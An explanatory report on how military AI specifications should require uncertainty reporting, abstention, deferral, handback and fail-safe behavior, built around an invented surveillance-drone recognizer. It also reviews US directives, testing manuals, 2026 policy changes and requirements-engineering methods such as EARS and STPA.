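# Requirements for uncertainty reporting, abstention and fail-safe behavior in military AI

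## What a military AI system can do when it is unsure or degraded

Requirements for uncertainty reporting, abstention and fail-safe behavior are the clauses of a military specification that state what an AI system must do when it cannot interpret what its sensors show, or when part of it stops working. They matter most for software that learns from data. A training procedure adjusts millions of internal numbers until the software labels a large set of example images correctly, so nobody writes out the rules by which it tells a truck from a missile launcher. The software may do very well on images that resemble the examples and badly on others, with no outward sign of the difference. The National Academies' *Test and Evaluation of DAF AI-Enabled Systems* (2023), a study of how the US Department of the Air Force tests AI, treats it as certain that fielded models will encounter conditions missing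 from their training data. It gives the example of a model that mislabels an object absent from its training data when the label informs a targeting decision.

In 2021 Maj. Gen. Daniel Simpson, a senior Air Force intelligence official, described an experimental target recognition program that had performed well under ideal conditions. The program first received data from a sensor that looked for a single missile at an oblique angle, then from another that looked for several missiles from almost directly above. Its accuracy fell to "maybe about 25 percent", while its own estimate of its success stood at 90%, according to Defense One's report *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate*. Simpson blamed the training data. These are one official's spoken figures for one test, so they give no general error rate. But the program's estimate should have warned users that accuracy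 had dropped, and it stayed high instead. Most of these requirements are meant to catch that fault.

From here on, this report uses an invented example of a surveillance drone watching a road network near a front line. The drone carries a recognizer, a learned model that assigns a class to something a sensor has detected. This one classifies ground vehicles as air-defense launchers, other military vehicles or civilian vehicles. In one hour the drone makes 400 detections. If the recognizer must label every detection, it gets 368 (92%) right and 32 wrong. The drone has no weapon, but a headquarters uses its labels to choose targets, so a wrong label can lead to an unintended engagement, which is the use of force against people or objects that commanders or operators did not intend to target.

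Ninety-two percent is high compared with some published figures. Air Force Times reported in March 2026 that Maven, the Pentagon's targeting and intelligence platform, identified objects correctly about 60% of the time, against 84% for human analysts, and less than 30% of the time in bad weather or poor visibility. The figures come from Pentagon data Bloomberg published in 2024, and newer software may well do better. A single average would not show the gap in accuracy between good and bad conditions.

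An average accuracy score can hide worse failures. If 368 of the 400 vehicles on the road were civilian, software that always answered "civilian vehicle" would also score 92% but would never find a launcher. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) gives the similar example of a model that is almost perfectly accurate but useless because it always predicts no terrorist attack.

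### The four behaviors

Most recognition systems give an answer for every input. *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021), a survey of models that can decline to answer, describes this as a drawback of ordinary machine learning where mistakes have serious consequences. A requirement can specify four alternatives.

The mildest response is to report doubt. The recognizer gives each label a confidence score, which should equal the probability that the label is correct, so the operator sees "launcher, 0.62" instead of "launcher". The system still issues the label, and the operator has to decide how much to trust it. That depends on calibration, the agreement between confidence scores and how often the labels prove correct. About four in five labels scored 0.80 should be correct, and the average score over the drone's 400 detections should be near 0.92.

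The recognizer can go further and abstain, declining to give a class because the evidence is too weak. The simplest rule, which *Classification with Reject Option* (2025) sets out, is to abstain when the highest class probability falls below a threshold. An abstention is called a deferral when the case then passes to a person. Coverage is the share of cases the system answers, and the selective error rate is the share of those answers that are wrong. When the drone is forced to answer every case, its coverage is 100% and its selective error rate is 8%. A stricter threshold should lower both, but it adds work for whoever receives the deferrals. At 400 detections an hour, an analyst would receive a new case every 90 seconds if only a tenth were deferred.

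A safe state is the condition the whole system enters after a fault or loss of competence because it carries the least risk in that situation. The drone might stop sending labels, keep recording video and fly to a holding point chosen before takeoff. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) describes one way to arrange this, which engineers call runtime assurance. Conventional, predictable software around the learned component monitors it and can intervene to guide the system to a fail-safe condition. Its responses range from an alert to automatic recovery maneuvers to a safe shutdown.

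The Department of Defense guidebook on AI-enabled systems describes an arrangement in which a decision module chooses in real time between the learned model and a less capable but more dependable alternative. The module might check whether the input lies outside the range of the training examples, or whether a tiny change to the input would produce a different answer. But the module is one more part that can fail, and testers must show that it correctly identifies when the model is dependable and that the switch happens in time.

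In handback, an automated system returns a task to a human operator during operation. Unlike deferral, which passes a single doubtful vehicle to a person, handback covers the entire job, so the labels stop and the operator has to search the video by eye. The guidebook allows a human to be the backup, and in that case it has testers look for problems of attention, fatigue, response time and bias.

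A specification is flawed if it treats deferral, handback and entering a safe state as interchangeable. Deferral and handback both need a working radio link and a person with time to respond. If jamming cuts a drone's link, it cannot defer to anyone, so a specification that requires only deferral leaves the drone's behavior undefined while the link is down. The specification must also define a safe state for that period.

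### Where the confidence score comes from

A neural network recognizer passes an image through many layers of arithmetic and ends with one raw score for each class. The raw scores can be any numbers, positive or negative. A last step, the softmax function, turns them into shares of a whole. It raises the constant *e* (about 2.718) to the power of each score and divides each result by the total:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

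Here $z_i$ is the raw score for class $i$ and $p_i$ is its share. Suppose one vehicle gets raw scores of 4 for launcher, 2 for other military vehicle and 1 for civilian vehicle. Raising $e$ to each score gives 54.6, 7.4 and 2.7. The shares are then about 84%, 11% and 4%, so the drone reports "launcher, 0.84".

Softmax guarantees only that the shares are positive and add up to one, as probabilities must. Doubling the raw scores to 8, 4 and 2 raises the launcher's share to 98%, even though the image, the label and the order of the classes have not changed.

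Ordinary training does not determine which of the two numbers is right. For each training image, it computes a penalty, the negative logarithm of the share that the network gave to the correct class, and adjusts the network to reduce it. The penalty is 0.17 at 84% and 0.02 at 98%, so even after the network labels its training images correctly, training can keep reducing the penalty by moving the raw scores further apart. This raises the network's confidence without necessarily making it more accurate on new images.

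In theory, if the network were tested on unlimited new images from the same conditions, it would get the lowest average penalty when its shares matched the true frequencies. But real training sets are finite, and a large network can fit one almost perfectly. The theory also doesn't cover images from other conditions, such as a new viewing angle.

Softmax has a second weakness that tuning on familiar images will not remove. It divides 100% among the listed classes, and the list has no "none of these" option. A vehicle of a kind that the developers never considered still receives three shares, and one of them may be 97%. The label with that share may fit the vehicle poorly and still fit better than the other two. A threshold on the score has the same problem. Hendrickx and colleagues note that the quality of rejection rules built on a model's own confidence depends heavily on how good that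 confidence measure is.

### Blurred, unfamiliar or broken

In this section, a system is "unsure" when the evidence or training behind its answer is too weak to support it, whether or not the software detects this. Researchers usually divide the causes into two kinds, aleatoric and epistemic. *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Hüllermeier and Waegeman, 2019) is a standard introduction to both.

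Aleatoric uncertainty comes from ambiguous evidence. At long range through haze, a launcher and a fuel truck may produce the same blur of pixels, and even a perfect recognizer could only divide its probability between them. More training images of the same blur do not help, but *JUCAL* (2026), a paper on calibrating classifiers, points out that extra features can reduce the ambiguity. A drone could obtain such features by making a closer pass or using a second sensor.

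Epistemic uncertainty comes from missing knowledge. For example, if an opponent mounts a launcher on a commercial truck chassis that appears nowhere in the training data, the system has no basis for judging the image, even if it is sharp.

Textbooks often define epistemic uncertainty as the uncertainty that more data removes. *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (Young, 2026) proves that this definition fails unless it specifies where the data come from. The proof uses a simple example with two places and a hidden fact that has two equally likely values. All the training data come from the first place, where the labels are random and carry no information about the hidden fact. At the second place, the label is the hidden fact. No amount of data from the first place reduces the one bit of uncertainty about the label at the second, but a single observation at the second place removes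 it.

In the drone example, another thousand hours of footage from roads where the new launcher never drives would give the recognizer no information about it. Rare sightings reduce the uncertainty only slowly. In a noisy version of Young's construction, if one training example in 10,000 comes from the second place, at least a quarter of the original uncertainty remains after the first 5,000 examples. The problem is less severe with real imagery, because older launchers provide some information about newer ones. A contract that orders "more data" still has to specify what the data must show.

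Aleatoric uncertainty (from ambiguous data) and epistemic uncertainty (from missing knowledge) do not separate neatly. Hendrickx and colleagues make a similar distinction between ambiguity rejection and novelty rejection, but they also count as ambiguity the errors of a model too simple for the pattern it has to learn. Those errors are closer to missing knowledge than to unclear input. *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (2024) argues that researchers use the two terms in different ways and for more concepts than two terms can cover. *Epistemic Deep Learning* (2025) cites recent work that questions whether anyone can cleanly separate the two in large models.

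Buyers can use the distinction between unclear images and unfamiliar objects even where the theory is muddled, because the two problems need different remedies. A blurred vehicle calls for another look. Another image from the same camera won't help the recognizer identify an unfamiliar launcher that it already sees clearly, so that case needs a person with other sources of information. The warning signs also differ. A blurred vehicle that resembles two known classes tends to spread the softmax shares and lower the confidence score. An unfamiliar vehicle need not lower the score at all, so a threshold on it may catch the first problem and miss the second.

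Unfamiliar vehicles are one instance of distribution shift, a difference between the data a system encounters in use and the data used to train or test it. Buyers try to limit this shift by defining an operating envelope, the conditions in which testers have shown that the system performs as required. An aircraft's envelope might be a range of altitudes, speeds and weather, and its behavior mostly changes smoothly within that range. The Department of Defense guidebook on AI-enabled systems cautions that learned models often lack this smoothness, so small changes in input can cause large changes in output, and unacceptable results can occur at scattered points throughout the tested range. Keeping the drone inside its envelope therefore reduces the need for the four behaviors but does not eliminate that need.

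Hardware and communication links can fail even when the recognizer itself is working perfectly. The Department of Defense guidebook on autonomous systems lists sensor failure modes and the self-monitoring of sensors among the things testers should evaluate, and it notes that an adversary can disrupt, deny or deceive a datalink. Some faults lower the recognizer's confidence score. Hendrickx and colleagues name broken sensors as one source of unfamiliar inputs, and a dirty lens blurs every picture. But the score can stay high during other faults. If a camera freezes on one frame, for example, the recognizer keeps receiving a sharp, familiar image of a road as it looked ten minutes ago. Only a direct check on the equipment, such as comparing time stamps, will reveal the fault.

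### Who does what

The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2025), a Washington research institute, concludes that no single part of the acquisition or operational communities is solely responsible for making AI systems safe and effective. The work is still divided among them, and confusion about who does what is a common reason a needed behavior is left out of a system.

The requirement writer, usually on a military staff, decides which of the four behaviors the system must show, what triggers each one, and how well each must work. The writer does not choose the method. The guidebook on AI-enabled systems treats even the use of AI as a design choice that should not appear as a requirement.

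The developer, usually a contractor, trains the recognizer and builds the monitors, and will tend to deliver whatever the contract rewards. The guidebook gives the hypothetical example of a chemical-attack detector whose developer earns contract incentives for detecting attacks. The developer then penalizes missed attacks so heavily in training that false alarms multiply, possibly until the detector is useless in the field. The same could happen to the drone if the contract paid only for finding launchers. Developers generally cannot work out the acceptable limits of error themselves, because those limits depend on the mission.

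Developmental testers check whether the system meets its technical specification, while operational testers check whether ordinary users can accomplish the mission with it under realistic conditions. The Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024) gives operational testers a set of test data that developers never see. That set must include examples unlike the training data, so an unfamiliar launcher should first appear there.

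The manual's glossary defines accuracy, precision (the share of positive labels that are correct) and recall (the share of true cases that the model finds), but has no entry for confidence or calibration. The guidebook on AI-enabled systems sorts a classifier's results into true and false positives and true and false negatives, and describes these as typically all that testers will measure. An abstention is none of these. Testers therefore have little reason to record coverage and selective error rate unless the requirement writer includes them in the specification.

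The operator reads the drone's confidence scores, decides the cases it defers and takes over when it hands back control. The manual includes the operator's ability to recognize and react to unexpected behavior in the evaluation, so a warning that nobody notices in time should count against the system.

The commander decides where to use the drone and how much weight its labels carry in a strike decision. The commander also has to consider which kinds of errors it makes, because its accuracy is 92% whether it mistakes 32 launchers for civilian trucks or 32 civilian trucks for launchers. Lt. Gen. Karen Gibson, a former director of intelligence at US Central Command, said that legal and moral responsibility ends with a commander, never with a machine or a software engineer, Air Force Times reported.

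## What existing rules demand of a system that is unsure or failing

The main US rule on weapons that can act by themselves is Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), which replaced a 2012 version. It defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further human intervention. A semi-autonomous weapon is meant to engage only the targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected.

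The directive covers both types of weapon but excludes unarmed platforms, so it does not apply to the surveillance drone, even though a headquarters picks targets from the drone's labels. It would apply if the same recognizer flew on a drone armed with a missile. The Department of Defense's Manual 5000.101, which governs operational testing, covers AI-enabled systems whether or not they carry weapons, so it applies to the surveillance drone.

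### Ending an engagement or asking the operator

The directive's closest equivalent to an abstention rule is that a weapon must end an engagement, or get more input from its operator before continuing, if it cannot complete the engagement within the time, area and other constraints that its commander and operator intended. Testing, training and doctrine must provide "sufficient confidence" that the weapon will stay within those constraints. The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012) named only a time limit and required these measures to "ensure" the behavior, which no finite amount of testing can do. The 2023 wording is more realistic, but it doesn't specify how much confidence is sufficient.

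An armed drone might have orders to strike launchers along one stretch of road in the next half hour. When the time runs out, the drone must stop or request operator input. If its radio link is down, it can only stop. But a low-confidence identification does not clearly trigger the clause. Ten minutes in, the recognizer might report "launcher, 0.55" for a vehicle well inside the permitted area, and the drone would still be within its time and area limits. The clause also mentions "other relevant environmental and operational constraints", so a requirement writer could make a minimum confidence score one of them. Without that addition, the directive has no explicit rule for a weapon that is within its limits but has not identified its target with confidence.

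Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (2026) describes a harder case. A brigade sends a swarm of drones against a formation of tanks that aerial reconnaissance spotted 20 minutes earlier, and the tanks scatter before the drones arrive. It is unclear whether the drones may then hunt for individual tanks that seem to belong to the formation. The directive allows an operator to select a particular formation as one target group, but not a whole class such as every tank of one model, and it has no rule for a group that breaks up. A recognizer could report 99% confidence in a tank's model, but that score would not show whether the operator chose that tank.

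Most autonomous weapons need approval from senior officials before formal development and again before fielding, with exceptions for uses such as defending a ship against incoming missiles. Before development, the officials must verify that the weapon is designed to end an engagement or seek input when it cannot stay within its limits. Their checklist for fielding does not repeat this requirement, although the general policy still requires tests to provide confidence that the weapon will behave this way. In cases of urgent military need, the deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior review, but the policy remains in force.

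### Status and shutdown

The directive requires an interface that trained operators can readily understand and that provides "transparent feedback on system status". The interface should make clear, for example, which actions the operator must perform and which the system will perform. The directive does not list what "status" includes, so a screen showing battery level, link strength and current mode might comply without showing a confidence score for any target. The directive also does not supply a scale for expressing doubt, such as the one US intelligence agencies use in written judgments.

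Operators must also have clear procedures for turning functions on and off. The directive incorporates the department's ethical principles for AI, including "governable", which calls for the ability to detect and avoid unintended consequences and to disengage or deactivate systems that show unintended behavior. Some autonomous weapons have a supervising operator, who by definition must be able to stop an engagement before it does unacceptable damage, even after the weapon has failed.

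A shutdown control helps only if a person or monitoring software notices the fault. In the case of the Air Force program that General Simpson described, an operator who saw only its inflated success estimate would have had no reason to switch the program off.

The directive also makes it expensive to add a fallback mode late, so programs should include fallback modes in their original requirements. If a developer adds one after initial operational testing, the Pentagon's operational test office can require tests of the new mode. It can also require a retest of the whole system if the developer changes how the system moves between modes. This precaution is sensible because a fallback that starts at the wrong moment is itself a hazard.

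### Never engaging is not compliance

The Department of Defense's 2023 directive defines failure broadly, as an actual or perceived loss of intended function or an inability to perform as intended. The causes it lists include jamming, decoys, software errors, degraded communications and "unanticipated situations on the battlefield". Labeling an unfamiliar launcher a civilian truck would count as a failure of the recognizer, even if every component worked.

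Designers must minimize the probability and consequences of failure, which is defined as reducing unintended engagements to acceptable levels "while meeting mission objectives". The definition states that this does not mean "never engaging targets", so a weapon that never fires would not meet the requirement.

If the surveillance drone abstained from labeling any of the 400 vehicles, it would make no wrong labels and find no launchers. It would still satisfy a requirement that capped only the selective error rate, so the requirement also needs a minimum coverage. The directive gives no figure for the cap or the minimum, because it leaves "acceptable levels" undefined.

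### Lost communications

The 2012 directive required semi-autonomous weapons on unmanned platforms to be designed so that, if communications degraded or failed, they would not select and engage targets that an authorized operator had not already selected. The weapon could still finish an attack on a target chosen before the link dropped. According to Just Security, early versions of the Switchblade 600, a US munition that loiters in the air before diving onto its target, had guidance that could do this.

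The 2023 directive has no such clause. Breaking Defense (2023) reported that Michael Horowitz, the Pentagon official who briefed reporters on the new version, called it "not a major policy change". Omitting the clause may be a smaller change than it looks, because a weapon designed to pick its own targets after losing its link has an autonomous mode and generally needs senior approval.

But that safeguard depends on what the designers intend, and a drone might also start choosing targets after a link failure because of a software error. The 2023 text covers this case only through its general requirement to minimize failures. A tester could check the 2012 rule directly by cutting the link and recording which targets the weapon engaged. To run the same test now, a program has to write the rule into its own specification. It also has to decide whether the aircraft should circle, return or land,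 because the 2012 rule prohibited one behavior without prescribing another.

An explicit rule would also make it easier to establish afterwards what a weapon was supposed to do. Just Security describes the dispute over the Kargu-2, a Turkish drone that Libyan government forces used against convoys and retreating fighters. Because the drones attacked without a data link to their operators, some analysts concluded they were fully autonomous. The manufacturer disputes this and says a human operator performs the drone's strike missions.

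### What operational testers must examine

Department of Defense Manual 5000.101 requires testers to evaluate how well users can predict and interpret a system's actions across its operating envelope, "including when the system exits the expected performance envelope". Test plans must account for conditions that could push the system beyond its expected limits. Simulation lets testers explore failures and degraded states too dangerous to stage with live equipment.

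For the surveillance drone, testers might insert footage of a launcher on an unfamiliar chassis and record how long analysts take to notice that the labels have become unreliable. The manual sets no time limit, so even a 40-minute delay would not breach a standard unless the program had set one.

The manual also requires test organizations to support the monitoring of fielded systems. Its examples include automated alerts, automatic disengagement and the ability to revert to an earlier version or a "safer mode" when performance becomes a problem. Test organizations must also enable timely detection of data drift, a gradual form of distribution shift. They do not build the system, so if the contract did not require a safer mode, they can only report that it is missing. This clause does not oblige the developer to supply one.

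The manual focuses on supervised learning, in which software learns from labeled examples, as the drone's recognizer does. It excludes generative AI, such as the language models that write text, and reinforcement learning, in which software learns by trial and error from rewards. It says it will be updated when test procedures for these technologies mature. Even so, it lists "hallucinations", its term for nonsensical or unfaithful generated content, among the things that can take a system outside its expected bounds.

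### No figure for calibration or abstention

Neither the directive nor the manual states how well calibrated a confidence score must be, or how often a system may or should abstain. The directive tasks the under secretary for research and engineering with overseeing "minimum thresholds of risk and reliability" for autonomy in weapons, and "concrete, testable requirements" for all the parts of a weapon that do not use AI. For AI, the under secretary is to work with the department's chief digital and AI officer on testable requirements that put the ethical principles and the department's responsible-AI strategy into practice.

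The manual requires a test strategy to explain how the program will derive measures that suit its mission, in addition to standard ones such as accuracy. A program can therefore add calibration, coverage and selective error rate, but it is not required to.

The rules do not require each program to choose its own figure and justify it, which is a stronger criticism than the lack of a single figure for the whole department. A single figure would make little sense, because a gun that defends a ship against missiles has seconds to act and the ship may be lost if the gun holds fire, while a surveillance drone can often take another look.

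### Changes under way in 2026

On June 5, 2026, President Donald Trump signed *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11*, which ordered the Pentagon to update Directive 3000.09 within 90 days, by September 3, and review it every year. Just Security described the update as still pending in late July, and the Pentagon does not appear to have announced a new version by early December. It could have issued one without publicity, so anyone drafting a contract should check which text is in force.

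The memorandum requires AI for national security to be reliable, robust, steerable and controllable. It defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system's operation and outcomes and take corrective action, which fits well with status reports and shutdown controls. But it defines a robust system as one that maintains "a level of performance" in varied circumstances, including outside its intended operating conditions. A developer could read this as a reason to keep the recognizer answering when it should abstain. The new directive could prevent this by counting a correct abstention as acceptable performance.

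Another clause bars any company from being able to disable or degrade an AI system that the military depends on without the government's knowledge and approval. A fallback that the government specified should comply, but an undocumented cutoff that a supplier added on its own might not.

In a letter to the Pentagon, Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) questioned whether the 90-day deadline allowed enough analysis of the risks to US troops. He also asked how the new directive would prevent friendly fire caused by autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons or by targeting recommendations. An unarmed drone that labels vehicles for a headquarters raises the same concern, although the 2023 directive excludes it.

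The Senate Armed Services Committee has proposed putting more detailed rules into law. According to Liang (2026), in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, the committee's draft of the annual defense authorization act would require methods for intervention or termination, "fail-safe mechanisms to enable manual control" and adequate monitoring data for the people in control. It would also create a repository of system failures, unintended behavior and near misses, which could show people writing requirements how often such faults occur. The committee's Republican majority accepted the text, which largely follows a bill by Democrats Chris Coons and Jack Reed.

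As Liang describes it, the Senate draft's fail-safe returns control to a human operator, which does not help a drone whose communications are jammed. The draft therefore does not fill the gap left by the 2012 clause on lost communications.

The House Armed Services Committee's version is less specific and would instruct the Pentagon to update its own policy with many of the same issues in mind. Both committees finished their drafts in June, and in the summer Liang judged it uncertain whether the Senate language would get through Congress.

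The Senate draft would make the operational test office responsible for ensuring that these weapons work as anticipated in realistic conditions. The office wrote Manual 5000.101 and approves exceptions to it for the programs it oversees. Liang reports that the Pentagon's 2026 budget request proposed cutting the office's funding by two-thirds. If Congress adopted both the cut and the new duties, the office would have far less money to check a longer list of behaviors.

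International talks have not produced a binding rule on what a military AI system must do when it is unsure or failing. A UN group of government experts has worked on autonomous weapons for years and was still discussing draft text, including basic definitions, in 2025, according to Just Security. The UN had aimed for a treaty banning fully autonomous weapons by 2026. Older treaties already require some landmines and torpedoes to become harmless by themselves.

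## Writing a requirement that can be tested

The requirement "The system shall fail safely" cannot be tested because it does not define "safely". If a tester cuts a surveillance drone's radio link and the drone begins to circle, one engineer can call that a pass while another calls it a failure because the circle is within range of enemy missiles. The Pentagon's rules leave most of the figures to each program, so the requirement writer has to supply the missing detail.

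Engineers at Rolls-Royce have dealt with the same problem in jet engines. In *EARS (Easy Approach to Requirements Syntax)* (2009), Mavin, Wilkinson and colleagues call a requirement untestable if nobody can prove it true or false once the system exists. They had also found in their work that early specifications often omit what a system should do about unwanted events such as failures and operator mistakes. Adding those requirements later is expensive.

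### The EARS sentence pattern

EARS splits a requirement into preconditions, a trigger, the name of the system, and the system's response. The requirement applies only if the preconditions already hold when the trigger occurs. "While" introduces a continuing state, "when" introduces an ordinary event, and "where" introduces an optional feature. Requirements for unwanted events have their own form, "if [event], then the system shall [response]", which makes them easy to find in a long document.

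Separating the state from the event matters when the right response to an event depends on the state. In one of the Rolls-Royce examples, a command for reverse thrust should deploy the thrust reverser when the aircraft is on the ground. Deploying it in flight could be catastrophic, so the engine controller must block the command then. Similarly, the drone could send an image of a doubtful vehicle to an analyst when its link works and store the image when the link is down.

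Mavin and colleagues tried their own pattern in a small trial on one section of an engine certification document. They counted eight kinds of problem before and after rewriting the section, and five disappeared.

The pattern also governs only the structure of the sentence. One of the rewritten engine requirements still forbids "unacceptable" thrust oscillations without giving a figure. "If the drone is uncertain, then the drone shall fail safely" follows EARS but is no easier to test than the original. Glinz (2019), in *Requirements Engineering I*, teaches a similar template with room for a restriction. In one example, a turnstile must receive its unlock command within 100 milliseconds of a valid card.

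### Finding the triggers

Hazard analysis helps the writer decide which "if" clauses the specification needs. The US Department of Defense's standard for it is *System Safety* (2012), or MIL-STD-882E. Document Center, a standards seller, lists an amended version, Change 1, as current, so a contract should cite that version.

The standard distinguishes a mishap, an event that causes unintended harm, from the hazard that could lead to it and the causal factor that triggers the hazard. Suppose the drone's camera freezes on a picture of a launcher at a junction. The launcher drives away and a bus stops in its place, but the drone keeps reporting a launcher there. The freeze is the causal factor, the false report is the hazard, and a strike on the bus would be the mishap.

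A mishap that could kill someone is "catastrophic", the worst of four severity categories. Its risk is high if its probability is "occasional", serious if "remote", and medium if "improbable", which generally means less than one in a million. But teams rarely have a sound probability for software, and the standard rules out basing one on historical data, in a passage that the software-testing company LDRA quotes. Instead, the standard uses severity and how much control the software has to determine how much analysis and testing the software requires.

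The standard also ranks remedies. Removing the hazard by design comes first, then reducing it by design, then adding engineered features that interrupt the chain of events. Warnings come fourth, ahead only of signs, procedures, training and protective equipment. A low confidence score on a screen is a warning, so a function that automatically stops the output of labels ranks above it.

System-theoretic process analysis (STPA) is another way to find triggers. It treats an accident as a failure of control, which can happen even when every component works as designed. Leveson and Thomas's *STPA Handbook* (2018) divides the method into four steps.

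The team begins with the losses it wants to prevent and the hazards, or system conditions, that could lead to them. The handbook advises against describing a hazard with words such as "unsafe" and "unintended" because they leave the condition undefined. "The drone reports a launcher where a civilian vehicle now stands" is therefore a better description of the drone's hazard than "unintended engagement."

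Next, the team draws who controls what. Here, an onboard monitor receives information about the camera and can order the recognizer to stop sending labels. In the third step, the team asks how that order could cause harm:

- The monitor does not stop the labels when the picture freezes.
- It stops them when the picture is live and a launcher is in view.
- It stops them too late, after a false report has reached headquarters.
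- It lets them resume too soon, while the picture is still frozen.

The second case is easy to overlook because MIL-STD-882E's list of harms covers death, injury, illness, and damage to property or the environment, but not a failed mission. STPA lets a team count a failed mission as a loss, so a drone stopping labeling without good reason is also a hazard.

The last step is to work out why each of these might happen. *STPA Introduction* (Thomas, 2024) gives the example of a spacecraft whose legs vibrate as they unfold during descent. The sensors register a touchdown, so the computer treats the craft as landed and disables the thruster while the craft is still in the air. The drone could have a similar flaw if its monitor checks only time stamps. A camera unit that puts a new time stamp on each copy of an old frame would make a frozen picture look live. The specification therefore needs to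 cover repeated pictures as well as old time stamps.

This step relies heavily on the analysts' imagination. *STPA Step 4 Building Scenarios* (Thomas, 2025) proposes a more formal procedure, partly because beginners get stuck here and partly to help reviewers find gaps.

The Department of Defense guidebook on autonomous systems describes a 2023 case in which a team applied STPA to an uncrewed aircraft flown by a neural network. The aircraft had already been through its mandatory airworthiness and safety reviews. The team found 50 more safety-critical issues, which led to 49 changes in the flight test procedures. Some handoffs between human and software were ambiguous, and the maneuver meant to make the transition safe might have been dangerous, which shows that a fallback needs its own hazard analysis. A second review of any kind might have found some of these issues, so this one case cannot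 show that STPA is better than other methods.

STPA does not produce probabilities or severities, and its results depend on the skill of the team. A program can use STPA to find triggers and MIL-STD-882E to prioritize them.

### The parts of a complete requirement

For the frozen camera, the EARS sentence might be: "While the drone is sending labels, if the camera repeats the same frame for 2 seconds, then the drone shall stop sending labels within 1 second and tell the operator that the picture has frozen." The figures here and in later examples are illustrative. The full requirement has eight parts.

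| Part | Frozen-camera example |
|---|---|
| Triggering condition | The camera repeats one frame for 2 seconds |
| Detection | Onboard software detects the freeze without help from the operator |
| Required response | The drone stops sending labels |
| Time limit | 1 second after the trigger |
| Operator message | "Picture frozen, labels stopped", with the time of the last live frame |
| Numerical threshold | The drone responds correctly to at least 99% of freezes and makes at most one false stop in 50 flight hours |
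| Conditions | Day and night, across the whole operating envelope |
| Method of proof | Testers insert frozen frames into recorded flights at times the developer does not know |

The mission should determine the time limit. At 400 detections an hour, the drone sends a label every nine seconds on average, so if the labels stop three seconds after a freeze begins, the drone will usually send no false report.

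Writers can easily confuse the triggering condition with its detection. If the sentence began "if the monitor detects a frozen picture", a monitor that never detected anything would comply, because the duty to respond would never arise. One EARS example has this weakness. It requires the engine controller to switch to a modeled airspeed if a fault flag is set, so it needs a companion requirement that the flag be set whenever the measured airspeed is wrong. The *STPA Handbook* avoids the problem by describing the actual state of the world rather than what the controller believes about it.

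MIL-STD-882E allows analysis, testing, demonstration or inspection as proof that a requirement has been met. Testers can time the response to a freeze, but they may only need to inspect the mission file to confirm that it contains a holding point. The guidebook on autonomous systems recommends failure path testing, in which testers feed a system invalid inputs or break its connections. They then check its error messages, records and fallback, and repeat the tests after each software change.

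### Three weak requirements, rewritten

A developer can meet each of the requirements on the left without giving the operator anything useful.

| Weak requirement | Useless way to meet it | Version a tester can pass or fail |
|---|---|---|
| "The drone shall report confidence." | Attach a score of 0.92 to every label. | When the drone sends a label, it shall attach a score from 0 to 1. On the agreed test set, the average score in each score band shall be within 0.05 of the share of correct labels. The lowest-scoring fifth of labels shall contain at least half of the wrong ones. |
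| "The drone shall abstain when uncertain." | Abstain on every vehicle, or on none. | On the agreed test set, the drone shall label at least 80% of vehicles, and at most 5% of those labels shall be wrong. It shall correctly label at least 60% of launchers. When it withholds a label, it shall send the image to an analyst within 5 seconds. |
| "The drone shall return to a safe state." | Circle on the spot until the fuel runs out. | While the drone is airborne, if no valid ground signal reaches it for 10 seconds, then it shall turn toward its preloaded holding point within 5 seconds. With a working link, it shall do this by mistake at most once in 100 flight hours. |

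A constant score of 0.92 is perfectly calibrated on the drone's 400 detections, because 368 of the labels are correct. But it does not help an analyst decide which labels to check. If the analyst picked 80 labels at random, they would contain about six of the 32 errors. Under the rewritten requirement, the 80 labels with the lowest scores must contain at least 16 errors. The calibration clause is still necessary, because scores can rank the labels well even if they are all too high.

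"Abstain when uncertain" lets the developer decide what counts as uncertain. The developer could set the drone to abstain only when its highest class probability is below 0.30, and it would never abstain, because three probabilities that add up to one cannot all be below a third. Testers also cannot prove from a single vehicle that the drone should have been uncertain about it, so under the new version they judge the results over a whole test set.

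The drone would miss the coverage floor if it labeled nothing and exceed the error ceiling if it labeled everything. If it withholds its 80 lowest-scoring labels and 16 of those would have been wrong, it sends 320 labels with 16 errors, which just meets both limits. Setting the limits requires weighing the harm from a wrong label against the burden of an extra deferral.

An overall minimum for coverage is still not enough. If 40 of the 400 vehicles are launchers, the drone could withhold labels from all 40 and from 40 difficult trucks, and still cover 80% of vehicles without ever reporting a launcher. The separate requirement for launchers prevents this because the drone must label at least 24 of them correctly. The 5% error limit would also allow the drone to label 16 civilian vehicles as launchers, so a commander may want a much lower limit on that error.

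The agreed test set matters as much as the percentages. The specification has to state the mix of weather and lighting in the test set or, better, set limits for each condition, because a system can have a good average and still perform poorly in haze.

Because a drone without a link cannot send its operator any information, the third requirement needs an accompanying one for the ground station: "If contact with the drone is lost for 10 seconds, then the ground station shall show the operator the time of last contact and the location of the holding point." EARS helps here because the writer has to name the system that must act. The specification also has to cover what happens when the link returns, including whether the drone resumes its mission or waits for an order.

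### What the 2025 guidebooks advise

The Pentagon's two 2025 test guidebooks give advice on writing testable requirements, but programs do not have to follow it. The guidebook on autonomous systems describes two mistakes made by engineers who have no experience with autonomy. Its example is a robot arm that must pick up a tool without hitting anything else.

Some engineers specify too much. They forbid a robot arm to touch any object but also require it to grasp a tool, or they list the objects it must avoid and omit any that enter the workspace later. Others delete every requirement that seems untestable and leave the designer with almost no guidance. A list of vehicle types on which a drone must abstain would also be incomplete, because it would omit any launcher not yet seen. Limits on error and coverage, tested on unfamiliar vehicles, make such a list unnecessary.

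The guidebook advises writers to specify what the system should do, not how, unless the method is itself a requirement. It also recommends setting measurable goals, recording the assumed operating conditions, and checking for conflicts between requirements. Programs should clearly divide responsibilities among the autonomy software, the runtime monitor and the fault-management software. Otherwise, if the camera froze, one component might command the drone to hold position while another commanded it to return home.

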